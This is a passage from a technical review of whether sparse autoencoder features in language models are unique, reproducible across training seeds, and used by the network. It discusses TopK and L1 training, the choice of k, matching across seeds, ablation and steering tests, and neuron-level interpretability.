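| Cost of sparsity | Every coefficient adds to an L1 penalty | No cost up to k coefficients, with k = K |
| Data | Any finite data set | Exact mixtures of K atoms |
| Allowed dictionaries | Any atoms of length one | No nearly dependent sets of 2K atoms |
| Effect of more atoms | Finer categories, until each ray has its own atom | More of the true features, most prevalent first |
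| Perfect hierarchy | Never optimal | Recovers parent and children |

A labrador's second coefficient always adds to an L1 penalty, but a TopK SAE doesn't penalize it as long as the total number of active coefficients stays within k. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues also doesn't cover the dictionary with one atom per ray, because its atoms can be almost parallel and it can fit only a finite number of directions.

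The theories give different advice about SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. In one such SAE, Anthropic found a cluster of similar atoms for San Francisco landmarks, including the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz. Peng and colleagues suggest that these atoms share a component for the city and the penalty was too strong. By Dorrell's condition, a weaker penalty would not make a perfect hierarchy stable. The weaker penalty would still favour a little absorption even when the features' strengths vary separately, because the parent is very weak on only a few inputs.

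In most real hierarchies, however, a child feature is sometimes active without its parent. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of parent and child features in their largest Gemini SAE, such as "food" and "potatoes". They required the parent to be active on roughly 70% or more of the inputs where the child was active. A child whose parent is missing from about 30% of those inputs easily passes Dorrell's pairwise test, so these pairs do not contradict it.

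### Choosing the wrong k

A small example shows how k changes the atoms. Suppose that two perpendicular features have strength 1 when present, and that inputs with only feature 1, only feature 2, and both are equally common. With k = 2, the true atoms reconstruct every input exactly. With k = 1, the reconstruction omits one feature whenever both are present, giving a squared error of 1. Tilting atom 1 by 32° towards atom 2 reduces that error to 0.11 but introduces an error of 0.28 when feature 1 occurs alone. The total error falls from 1 to 0.38, so training to minimize it favors the blended atom.

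When k is too large, reconstruction error can fail to distinguish the true atoms from wrong ones. If the same two features never occur together, the correct k is 1. With k = 2, the true atoms reconstruct every input exactly, but so do atoms along (1, −0.3) and (−0.3, 1) when both are used for each input.

According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs with too few active features learn mixtures of correlated features, while those with too many can learn degenerate mixtures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that many commonly used SAEs have too few active features.

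Researchers have not agreed on how to find the right k. Peng and colleagues mention a proposal to tune it until the atoms are as close to perpendicular as possible. In their SAEs, the median cosine similarity among atoms for words beginning with "a" fell from 0.144 at size 32,768 to 0.008 at size 131,072, but k also doubled. In their simulations, moderate errors in k did little harm to recovery. A k that was far too low especially reduced the agreement between feature activities across dictionary sizes, even where the atoms still matched.

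The theory gives no reason for k to grow with the dictionary, because K is a property of the data. Yet retraining the small SAEs with k = 128 made their atoms less persistent in five of the six cases in the table. One explanation is that a small dictionary contains only some of the features in each text, so a large k forces it to activate unrelated atoms. If so, the best k for a small dictionary could be well below K, a situation the recovery theorem does not cover. Texts also differ in how many features they contain, so any single k will be too small for some and too large for others.

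### Are the features canonical?

Leask and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAE features are canonical, meaning that they are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Shi and colleagues describe two of their tests:

- For completeness, they moved atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Adding all the atoms without a close counterpart in the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by about 10%, so the smaller SAE had missed some information.
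- To see whether atoms could be broken down, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE. With 2,304 atoms of its own, about four of them active at a time, it explained 55% of the variance.

The missing information fits the theory of atomic features, which predicts that small dictionaries lack the less prevalent features. The second result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the atoms of a large SAE can be broken down using a much smaller set. Peng and colleagues could reply that the large SAE had learned combinations of features because k was too low.

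Peng and colleagues also did the reverse, breaking down atoms from a smaller SAE into atoms from a larger one. One atom from their Gemini SAE of size 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. A weighted sum of 17 atoms from the largest SAE reproduced it with a cosine similarity of 0.975, and several of the 17 had a clear meaning of their own, such as the film franchise.

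So atoms from a large SAE can be approximate combinations of a smaller set, and atoms from a small SAE can be combinations of atoms from a larger one. Writing one set in terms of another therefore doesn't show which is more basic. Leask and colleagues used their second SAE to reconstruct only the atoms, and it left 45% of the variance unexplained. They also did not test whether its components matched anything in the network's activations.

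## Do separately trained sparse autoencoders find the same features?

Suppose two researchers train SAEs of the same size on the same activations, but with different random seeds. If the training problem has one best solution, up to order and scale, and both runs reach it, the two dictionaries will match. If the dictionaries differ, either several solutions fit about equally well or at least one run did not reach the best one. In both cases, the learned features depend partly on chance, so in practice training has not identified them.

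Agreement between runs is limited evidence that they found the true features, because every run can make the same mistake. With an L1 penalty, a dictionary that absorbs "dog" into "labrador" has a lower loss than the true one, so separate runs would tend to agree on the wrong atoms. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on synthetic data with 100 known atoms in 80 dimensions (*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*). The dictionaries of ordinary TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.57 to one another but only 0.48 to the true dictionary, so the runs shared some errors.

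Even so, agreement is often a good sign. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods in 16 synthetic settings and found that agreement between runs correlated strongly with recovery of the truth, at r = 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for coefficients. But the true atoms in these settings were nearly perpendicular and the features had no hierarchy, so there was little to lead every run to the same wrong answer.

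### Thirty percent in common

The best-known measurement on language models comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by Paulo and Belrose (2025). They first trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only their initial weights differed.

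Paulo and Belrose matched the two SAEs' features twice with the Hungarian algorithm, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. They called a feature shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

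Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Training more SAEs produced counterparts for some of the unmatched features, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. The decline in the unmatched share fitted a curve that levels off above zero better than one that falls to zero, so some features might stay unique to one run no matter how many seeds researchers try.

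### What the percentage depends on

Features match across seeds much more often in small dictionaries. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE with only 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning into types, and 93% of its features matched between seeds. The table compares this with larger SAEs. All the figures use a matching threshold of 0.7, which Paulo and Belrose apply to both encoder and decoder directions.

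| Source | Model | Features | Share matched between two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 15 | 93% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 512 | 92% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 4,096 | 87% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 32,768 | 55% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

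The rows of the table differ in more than dictionary size, but Paulo and Belrose also varied size alone on Pythia-160M, and the overlap fell as the dictionary grew. Raising k lowered it too, while longer training raised it. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports a large effect of k on Pythia-70M. With three seeds and 8,192 features, 64% of features had a match in both other runs at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256 most features were almost never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% had a match in both other runs.

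Separately trained SAEs with large dictionaries can learn different features even when the data determine a single correct dictionary. Choi and colleagues generated a million synthetic activation vectors in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active features each. The average similarity between a TopK SAE's dictionary and the true one was 0.98 with 3,072 atoms, 0.81 with 6,144 and 0.23 (close to chance) with 9,216. A different training method recovered all these dictionaries almost perfectly, so the data contained enough information to recover them, and the poor matches came from TopK training.

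A threshold of 0.7 is fairly lenient, because it accepts directions up to 45° apart. Even if two features at that threshold are active on the same inputs with the same strength, the squared difference between their contributions is 60% of the squared size of either one. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched features are interchangeable in two vision models. Li removed a feature from the activations, separately removed its match found by another SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. A simple rule requiring a decoder similarity of at least 0.96 predicted the result correctly for at least 96% of pairs.

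Paulo and Belrose's results barely changed when they let each feature take its nearest neighbour instead of requiring a one-to-one matching. A stricter test also requires the encoder directions to match, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports counts with and without this requirement.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparing activations can in principle give a completely different answer from comparing directions. For example, suppose two SAEs each have one atom for French in emails and another for French in books, all with the same direction. The email atom of the first SAE and the book atom of the second have a directional similarity of 1, but they are never active on the same input. Such disagreement seems rare among features that recur in every run. Lim and colleagues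 found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of these features and those of their matches.

Most of these studies also give every run the same data in the same order, which probably increases the agreement between runs. Wang and colleagues trained one SAE on the Pile and another on Dolma, two large text collections, and the similarity between the two SAEs' dictionaries was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower than for two SAEs trained on the same collection.

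### Ninety-six SAEs on GPT-2

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each feature recurs across SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, so two SAEs shared about 75% of their features on average. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% had intermediate rates, averaging about 0.62. The 75% figure is the one to compare with the 30% for Llama 3 8B, because both compare two SAEs at a time, although the model, dictionary size and matching rule also differ.

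With longer training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. Dictionary size had a less regular effect than in the table above. When the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much unstable features matter by switching off random sets of features and reconstructing the activations without them. Unstable features are active less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%), so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still barely changed the explained variance, and GPT-2's next-token predictions became only slightly worse when it used the reconstructions. Removing stable features did much more damage. However, the test didn't adjust for how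 strongly features are active, and more of the stable features have very large coefficients, which could explain part of the difference.

Many unstable features respond to fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often respond to phrases or grammatical constructions. The word "substring" appeared in the automatically generated descriptions of 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones.

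As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features were stable across seeds, yet automated scoring rated many of the features as interpretable. Comparing several seeds can therefore reveal a problem that is easy to miss when each feature has a plausible description.

### Why an L1 penalty may give more stable features

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features between seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite in the settings they selected. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) mention that different numbers of dead features might explain part of this conflict.

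The measurements on GPT-2 support Paulo and Belrose. In an L1 SAE with about 62 active features per token, 81% of features were stable and 0.3% were unstable. In a TopK SAE with 64 active features per token, 52% were stable and 10% were unstable. But the L1 SAE explained less of the variance, 83% compared with 89% for the TopK SAE.

The loss functions may explain why L1 features are more stable than TopK features. When k is too large, wrong atoms can have as low a TopK loss as the true ones, as in the earlier example of two features that never occur together. An L1 penalty would favour the true atoms in that example, because representing a single feature of strength 1 with the wrong atoms raises the L1 norm from 1 to about 1.5. This would also explain why TopK SAEs become less stable as k grows. But an L1 penalty also encourages absorption, so its more stable features are not necessarily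 closer to the true ones.

### Different features, similar subspaces

When a feature is unstable, meaning it fails to reappear in another SAE, the other SAE may have missed that part of activation space or covered it with different features. Gerasimov and colleagues present evidence for the second explanation. They measured effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions uses. Unstable features had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other SAEs. A linear classifier trained to recognize one SAE's unstable features from their directions worked almost as well on another SAE.

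However, these subspaces are large. An effective rank of 59% corresponds to about 450 dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would contain, on average, 59% of a direction's squared length. Knowing the subspace therefore narrows down the unstable features only a little, even though the subspace is reproducible.

A synthetic model shows that SAE features can differ between training runs even when they span similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each input was the sum of eight features, all with strength 1. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly with every seed, but the features they learned in place of the other 20 reappeared in other runs only about a quarter of the time. As a group, these learned features still spanned similar subspaces across runs.

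Gerasimov and colleagues' claim that the 20 features are identifiable only as a subspace seems too strong. If each input contains eight different features, about a third of the inputs contain exactly one of the 20. Subtracting the other seven features from such an input leaves that feature on its own. The researchers recovered many of the 20 more accurately with a similar procedure, so the data contained more information about them than the SAEs extracted.

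Rotation within the plane also cannot fully explain the low reappearance rate if the threshold was again 0.7. Even if an SAE had only four evenly spaced atoms in the plane, every direction there would be within 45° of one of them, close enough to match. The learned atoms probably also contain parts of the other 80 features. In a subspace with hundreds of dimensions, by contrast, two unrelated sets of atoms would rarely match.

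Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded parts of a dictionary were more stable across seeds, although they had expected them to be less stable because different seeds could rotate them more freely. The best single predictor that a feature would reappear was its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Lenient matching does not explain this, because the activations of matched features agreed most closely where the dictionary was most crowded. The result shows that crowding alone does not make features unstable, but it is compatible with the evidence from GPT-2, because features can share a 450-dimensional subspace without being close neighbours.

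GPT-2 might also represent more rare word fragments than the SAE has room for, and each run would then learn a different subset. This would explain why so many interpretable features appear in only one run, and why a larger dictionary reduced instability at layer 4 of GPT-2. It would not explain the large increase in instability in Pythia-160M.

### Concepts with several dimensions

Some concepts do not correspond to a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show that the days of the week lie on a circle in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and that temperatures, years and colours lie on other curved shapes. They model an activation vector as a sum of points from a few such shapes, each of which lies in its own small subspace.

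Suppose the seven days of the week are equally common and evenly spaced around a circle, and an SAE represents them with four atoms at right angles in the same plane. Rotating the atoms by a seventh of a circle gives each day the code its neighbour had before. The average error and sparsity stay the same, so the data determine the plane but not which of these positions the atoms take within it.

With seven atoms, one for each day, the sparsest dictionary is unique again. For a quantity that varies continuously around a circle, with every position equally common, no finite number of atoms would determine the rotation. Whether we can identify individual atoms therefore depends on the dictionary's size and the distribution of the concept's values, as well as the number of dimensions.

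Bhalla and colleagues therefore ask whether an SAE captures the subspace as a whole, meaning that the same small group of atoms reconstructs every point on the shape to within a small error. They prove that ideal sparse coding captures a k-dimensional subspace if three conditions hold:

- Some k atoms span the subspace.
- No two atoms in the dictionary have an absolute cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more.
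- The reconstruction error is small.

The theorem assumes that suitable atoms exist, not that training finds them. Its limit on the similarity between atoms is also strict, at 1/3 for a plane. If coefficients cannot be negative, a circle around the origin exceeds this limit, because representing it takes at least three atoms, and at least two of them must have an absolute similarity of 0.5 or more.

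In five types of SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B, reconstructing a shape well took many more atoms than its subspace has dimensions. Among the atoms for years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs trained from different seeds learn different features because many different sets of atoms can reconstruct the same shape equally well. This is plausible, but they did not compare seeds. One test would be to check whether the atoms for days span the same plane in every run, even when the atoms themselves differ. The unstable features in GPT-2 mostly concern word fragments, so concepts like days and years probably account for only some of them.

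### Ordering, anchoring and pooling

If several dictionaries fit equally well, researchers can make their results reproducible by adding a rule that selects one. Wang and colleagues train an SAE to reconstruct its inputs from only its first ℓ features, for many values of ℓ, so that the most useful features come first. They prove that this recovers the true features in order, but the proof relies on the dictionary already being unique up to permutation and scaling. In that case, ordering only fixes how the features are numbered, which could also be done by matching features between dictionaries.

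Ordering the features can still change which ones an SAE learns. On the synthetic data with 100 atoms, the ordered SAE's dictionary had a similarity of 0.81 to the true one, compared with 0.48 for TopK. The true features in this test had very unequal frequencies, which suits ordered SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, Wang and colleagues compared ordered SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, which order features only in a few nested groups. The first features of the ordered SAEs were more stable than those of the Matryoshka SAEs, but average stability over the whole dictionary was lower.

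When every basis of a subspace fits equally well, ordering the features works much like principal component analysis, which takes the direction with the most variance first. The resulting basis is reproducible if the variances differ, but the choice of basis is a convention, and the directions may not correspond to separate concepts.

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, require each dictionary atom to be a weighted average of fixed reference points, usually the centres of clusters of activation vectors. Fel and colleagues reported much more stable dictionaries, but Brzozowski and Chung showed that all the runs had started from the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. When they started from random weights on Pythia-160M, the average cosine distance from an atom to its nearest counterpart in another run fell to about 0.35 after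 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

Cosine similarity, the usual score, can also make anchored dictionaries look more alike than they are. If the activations have a large mean, all the cluster centres point in roughly the same direction from the origin. For Pythia-160M, the average cosine similarity between two cluster centres was 0.36 before Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean and 0.002 afterwards. In this experiment, archetypal SAEs were stable because they shared a starting point. Requiring atoms to be averages of data points did not help separate runs converge, though it may have other benefits.

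Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several separately trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates and briefly trained the resulting SAE. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It scored slightly higher on two of four standard tests and slightly lower on the other two.

Pooling selects the features that training finds most reliably, without imposing an arbitrary order or starting point. But if every run makes the same mistake, such as absorbing "dog" into "labrador", the pooled dictionary will include that mistake. Pooling also leaves out the unstable features without showing how to divide up the subspace they span. During the final training, some of the selected features drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that such directions help with reconstruction.

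Choi and colleagues instead try to solve the original problem better. They replace the encoder with a separate search for each input's code, using an L1 penalty to choose the active atoms and then recalculating their coefficients without the penalty. They also penalize similar atoms for being active together. This method recovered the large synthetic dictionaries on which TopK failed. On real activations from vision and language models, it improved agreement between seeds by 17.6% for dictionaries and 35.9% for coefficients, relative to the average of six types of SAE. Nelson and colleagues saw no gain in stability when they gave their SAE a better encoder on Pythia-160M. Since Choi and colleagues' method also uses an L1 penalty, its greater stability on real activations may come partly from that penalty rather than from more accurate codes.

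## Does a reproducible feature correspond to a unit the network uses?

An SAE is trained only on the activations of one layer. If we keep a network's layers up to that one and replace all the later ones, the activations stay the same, and so do the best dictionary, its uniqueness and the agreement between seeds. But the new layers may depend on different parts of the activations. A theorem about activations alone therefore cannot establish which features a network uses.

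For example, let h = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and the two features rarely occur together. Sparse coding finds both directions with every seed. If the later layers read only along w₁, the network doesn't use z₂, even though z₂ can be decoded from the activations. If they compute z₁² + z₂² instead, both features matter, but the blends (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 describe the computation equally well because they have the same sum of squares.

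A feature can also reflect the data rather than anything the network has learned. Even with random weights, a language model's first layer gives each word its own vector. Apart from information about position, these vectors form a dictionary with one active atom at a time, which is the easiest case for a unique sparse code. An SAE could therefore find a stable feature for "Paris" in an untrained network.

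### Random networks and random directions

As a control, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights in 2025. Automated scoring rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. So a high score is not evidence that a network has learned a feature, because the feature may just follow a pattern in the text. But this result does not show that trained and random networks have the same features, or that trained networks don't use theirs.

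Gerasimov and colleagues found hardly any features that were stable across seeds in a random GPT-2, but the example of word vectors suggests that a random network can have stable features in its earliest layers.

According to Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) randomized the SAE instead of the network, training SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so good scores on those evaluations do not show that training has found the right directions.

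Atoms that barely move can still learn something. An atom that turns by only 18° can gain a cosine similarity of 0.31 with a direction perpendicular to its starting direction, far more than two random directions in 768 dimensions usually have. SAEs restricted like this should also fail a comparison between seeds, because their starting directions are unrelated. Unlike interpretability scores, agreement between seeds therefore makes it unlikely that the directions are arbitrary, but it does not show whether later layers use them.

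### Predicting a label

Another common test is whether a feature predicts some property of the input. When thousands of features are tested, many will seem to do so by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, corrects for this on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and the 512 most active of an SAE's 32,768 features.

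The method gives each feature an artificial twin, which has the same correlations with the other features but no link to the label. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty predicts the label from all 1,024 variables, including the twins. Each feature's score is the absolute value of its weight minus the absolute value of its twin's weight. A feature unrelated to the label is equally likely to score above or below zero, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates the number of false discoveries among the strongly positive ones. The method selected 129 features with the expected share of false discoveries limited to 10%.

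Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations. A feature for a film's genre could fail the test and still help the model predict the next word. Passing the test is also no evidence that the model uses a feature, since the labels came from people, not the model. A feature for the word "awful" would probably pass even in a random network. The guarantee is only approximate, because the twins came from a Gaussian model, while SAE coefficients are often exactly zero.

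### Detecting a feature and steering with it

Evidence that a network uses a feature has to come from interventions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests SAE features in a toy network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 features into eight dimensions, h = Wx, and reconstructs them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each feature is zero 95% of the time. The loss weights some features more than others, and the trained network represents the 22 most important and drops the other ten.

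Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 atoms on h and matched each of the 22 features to the atom with the highest absolute cosine similarity. Each pair then went through two tests:

- For ablation, only the chosen feature is present. Bal sets the matched atom's coefficient to zero and divides the drop in that feature's output by the average change in the other outputs.
- For steering, the feature is absent. Bal sets the atom's coefficient to a fixed value, with the same sign as the match, and compares the rise in the feature's output with the other changes.

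The table gives the results for two SAEs, with the ratios from these tests as a measure of specificity. The medians cover every match at or above 0.90, including a few for the ten dropped features.

| | k = 4 | k = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Features matched with a cosine of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matched atoms that never respond to their feature | 2 | 3 |
| Median ablation specificity | 134 | 68 |
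| Median steering specificity | 38 | 17 |

Most well-matched atoms did respond to their features. The five exceptions had cosines between 0.986 and 0.9998, and all five failed to respond for the same reason. For example, features 1 and 8 point in almost exactly opposite directions, so one atom was the best match for both. Coefficients cannot be negative, so the atom is active for feature 1 but never for feature 8, and switching it off when only feature 8 is present changes nothing. However, giving the atom a negative coefficient raises the output for feature 8, with a specificity of 310.

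This result depends partly on how Bal matched the atoms. The SAE has no negative coefficients, so it can reconstruct feature 8 properly only by using another atom that points roughly in the feature's direction. That atom may detect feature 8 well, but the matching would miss it if its cosine were slightly lower. Comparing signed cosines would avoid all five cases. Steering also used a negative coefficient, which the SAE itself never produces.

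Bal reports in the abstract that up to 77% of well-matched features in the weaker SAE have an atom that never responds. That figure comes from an earlier run and counts all 22 features, however poorly they matched. Only one of the 17 unresponsive atoms had a cosine above 0.90. In the rerun shown in the table, 3 of the 18 well-matched features had an unresponsive atom. Recovery by this type of SAE also varied, from about 11% of features in the earlier experiments to 82% in the rerun.

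Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 on 83 concepts, each with eight prompts that contained the concept and eight that did not. Bal took the difference between the average activations on the two sets as the concept's direction. Only seven concepts had an atom whose cosine with that direction was at least 0.5, and one of those atoms never responded to its concept. The median ablation specificity was 1.6, so switching off a matched atom typically affected the intended concept only slightly more than the others. Seven concepts are too few to estimate a general rate.

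Even when steering with an atom works, the atom may not be a unit the network uses. Suppose the later layers depend only on the activation's component along w₁. An atom at 60° to w₁ then has half the effect of an atom along w₁, and doubling its coefficient makes the effects equal. Many atoms can therefore steer equally well, although the later layers use only one direction.

### Training on the network's output

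Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to preserve GPT-2's predictions. They replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's output, ran the remaining layers as usual, and minimized the KL divergence between the new and original predictions, plus an L1 penalty. This loss does not require the SAE to reconstruct the activations at that layer. Another version is also trained to match the original activations in later layers.

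The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 that raise GPT-2's loss by similar amounts.

| What the SAE learns to match | Increase in loss | Active features per token | Features in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 0.145 | 69 | 26,000 |
| Output | 0.144 | 28 | 22,000 |
| Output and later activations | 0.125 | 37 | 15,000 |

The standard SAE needed about two and a half times as many active features as the end-to-end SAE to reach the same performance, which means that many of those active features must represent information that matters little to the output. Braun and colleagues also found a direction that matters little to the output, which a standard SAE represented faithfully and the version in the last row did not.

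But the purely end-to-end SAEs learned quite different features from different seeds, while the standard SAEs and the version with later activations learned similar ones. One likely reason is that many different reconstructions lead to the same output. For example, if the output depended on only one weighted sum of the 768 activations, the SAE could change its reconstruction in the other 767 dimensions without affecting the output.

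The purely end-to-end SAE also produced very different activations in the later layers, even though the predictions were similar, so it may have relied on computations that the original network does not perform. Training the SAE to match the later activations as well left much less room for this and made it only slightly less sparse. That version is therefore the best candidate for features that are both reproducible and important to the output. However, its training optimizes the dictionary as a whole to preserve the network's behaviour, and does not test what each feature does.

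### Finding directions with queries

With access to the network, we can also choose inputs that never occur in the stored data. Suppose that part of a network computes a sum of ridge functions, each of which depends on its input through a single direction:

f(x) = σ₁(v₁·x) + … + σₙ(vₙ·x).

Here the directions vᵢ describe the computation itself. *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (2025) gives a method for recovering them by querying f at inputs the analyst chooses. Each direction can have its own activation function σᵢ, and there can be more directions than dimensions.

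A small example with ReLU units shows why this is possible:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

We can estimate the gradient of f at any point from a few nearby queries. It is (1, 1) at the point (0.4, 0.5) and (2, 2) at (0.6, 0.5). The difference, (1, 1), is the direction of the third unit, which switches on between the two points. Comparing gradients across x₁ = 0 and across x₂ = 0 gives the directions of the other two units. If the stored inputs followed a standard Gaussian distribution, their distribution would be the same in every direction, and no dictionary learned from them could identify the units' directions.

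For many other activation functions, the Fourier transform can separate the units. The transform of a ridge function lies entirely on the line through the origin in that function's direction, so n ridge functions give n lines, like data with one active feature at a time. Squares are an exception because their transforms lie at the origin, where all the lines meet, so even unlimited queries cannot distinguish z₁² + z₂² from the same sum written with the two blends.

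In a deeper network, a method must also separate the layers. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) does this for a restricted class of networks with polynomial activations. After recovering the earlier layers, its method estimates gradients from queries to find the subspace that the next layer's directions span. Because the subspace alone does not determine the individual directions, the method needs a further step to find them.

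Researchers with this kind of access to a language model usually also have its weights. Each output of a standard feedforward layer is a sum of ridge functions whose directions are the input weights of the layer's neurons, so these queries would mostly recover the neurons.

### How a nonlinearity singles out the neurons

A feedforward layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinearity separately to each coordinate of the product, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. These coordinates are the neurons. Without the nonlinearity, we could rotate them and undo the rotation in the second matrix, so no set of coordinates would be special.

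ReLU prevents this. For example, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45°, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The same problem arises for any new coordinate that blends two old ones, because a negative value in one can cancel a positive value in the other before ReLU removes it. The only invertible linear changes that avoid this problem are reordering and positive rescaling. The layer's computation therefore determines its neurons up to permutation and scaling, like the sources in linear ICA.

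This argument does not apply to the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. After small adjustments for normalization, we can rotate the residual stream and change the weights to compensate, without affecting the output. Researchers who study the residual stream therefore need another way to choose directions.

A basis can also be unique without being meaningful. Later layers take weighted sums of neurons as input, so a network could spread one concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. Zhou and Klindt prove that each neuron follows one latent variable, but their theorem requires as many neurons as latent variables, so it does not cover superposition.

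### Are individual neurons meaningful?

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this impression was mostly wrong. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90% in Qwen3-32B have one main role, about 7% have two related roles, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures arise as a neuron extends its role step by step during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

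Cammarata also re-examined a well-known circuit in an image network, which seemed to store a car feature in a set of dog neurons. According to the essay, nothing in the network reads that combination of neurons. If so, the circuit is not an example of the network using a feature in superposition.

The 90% figure is preliminary, and it depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, finds the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. The network is the same, so apart from sampling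 error, the difference must come from better tools and different criteria.

Interventions give stronger evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The model therefore relies mostly on a small share of strong activations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used them to trace circuits.

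Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents describe individual neurons in words, then used the descriptions to simulate the neurons' strong activations. When a neuron was switched off, the simulated activations repaired 73% as much of the damage as the best possible simulation could. A judge model given only a description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, which makes the test easier than closely related passages would. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

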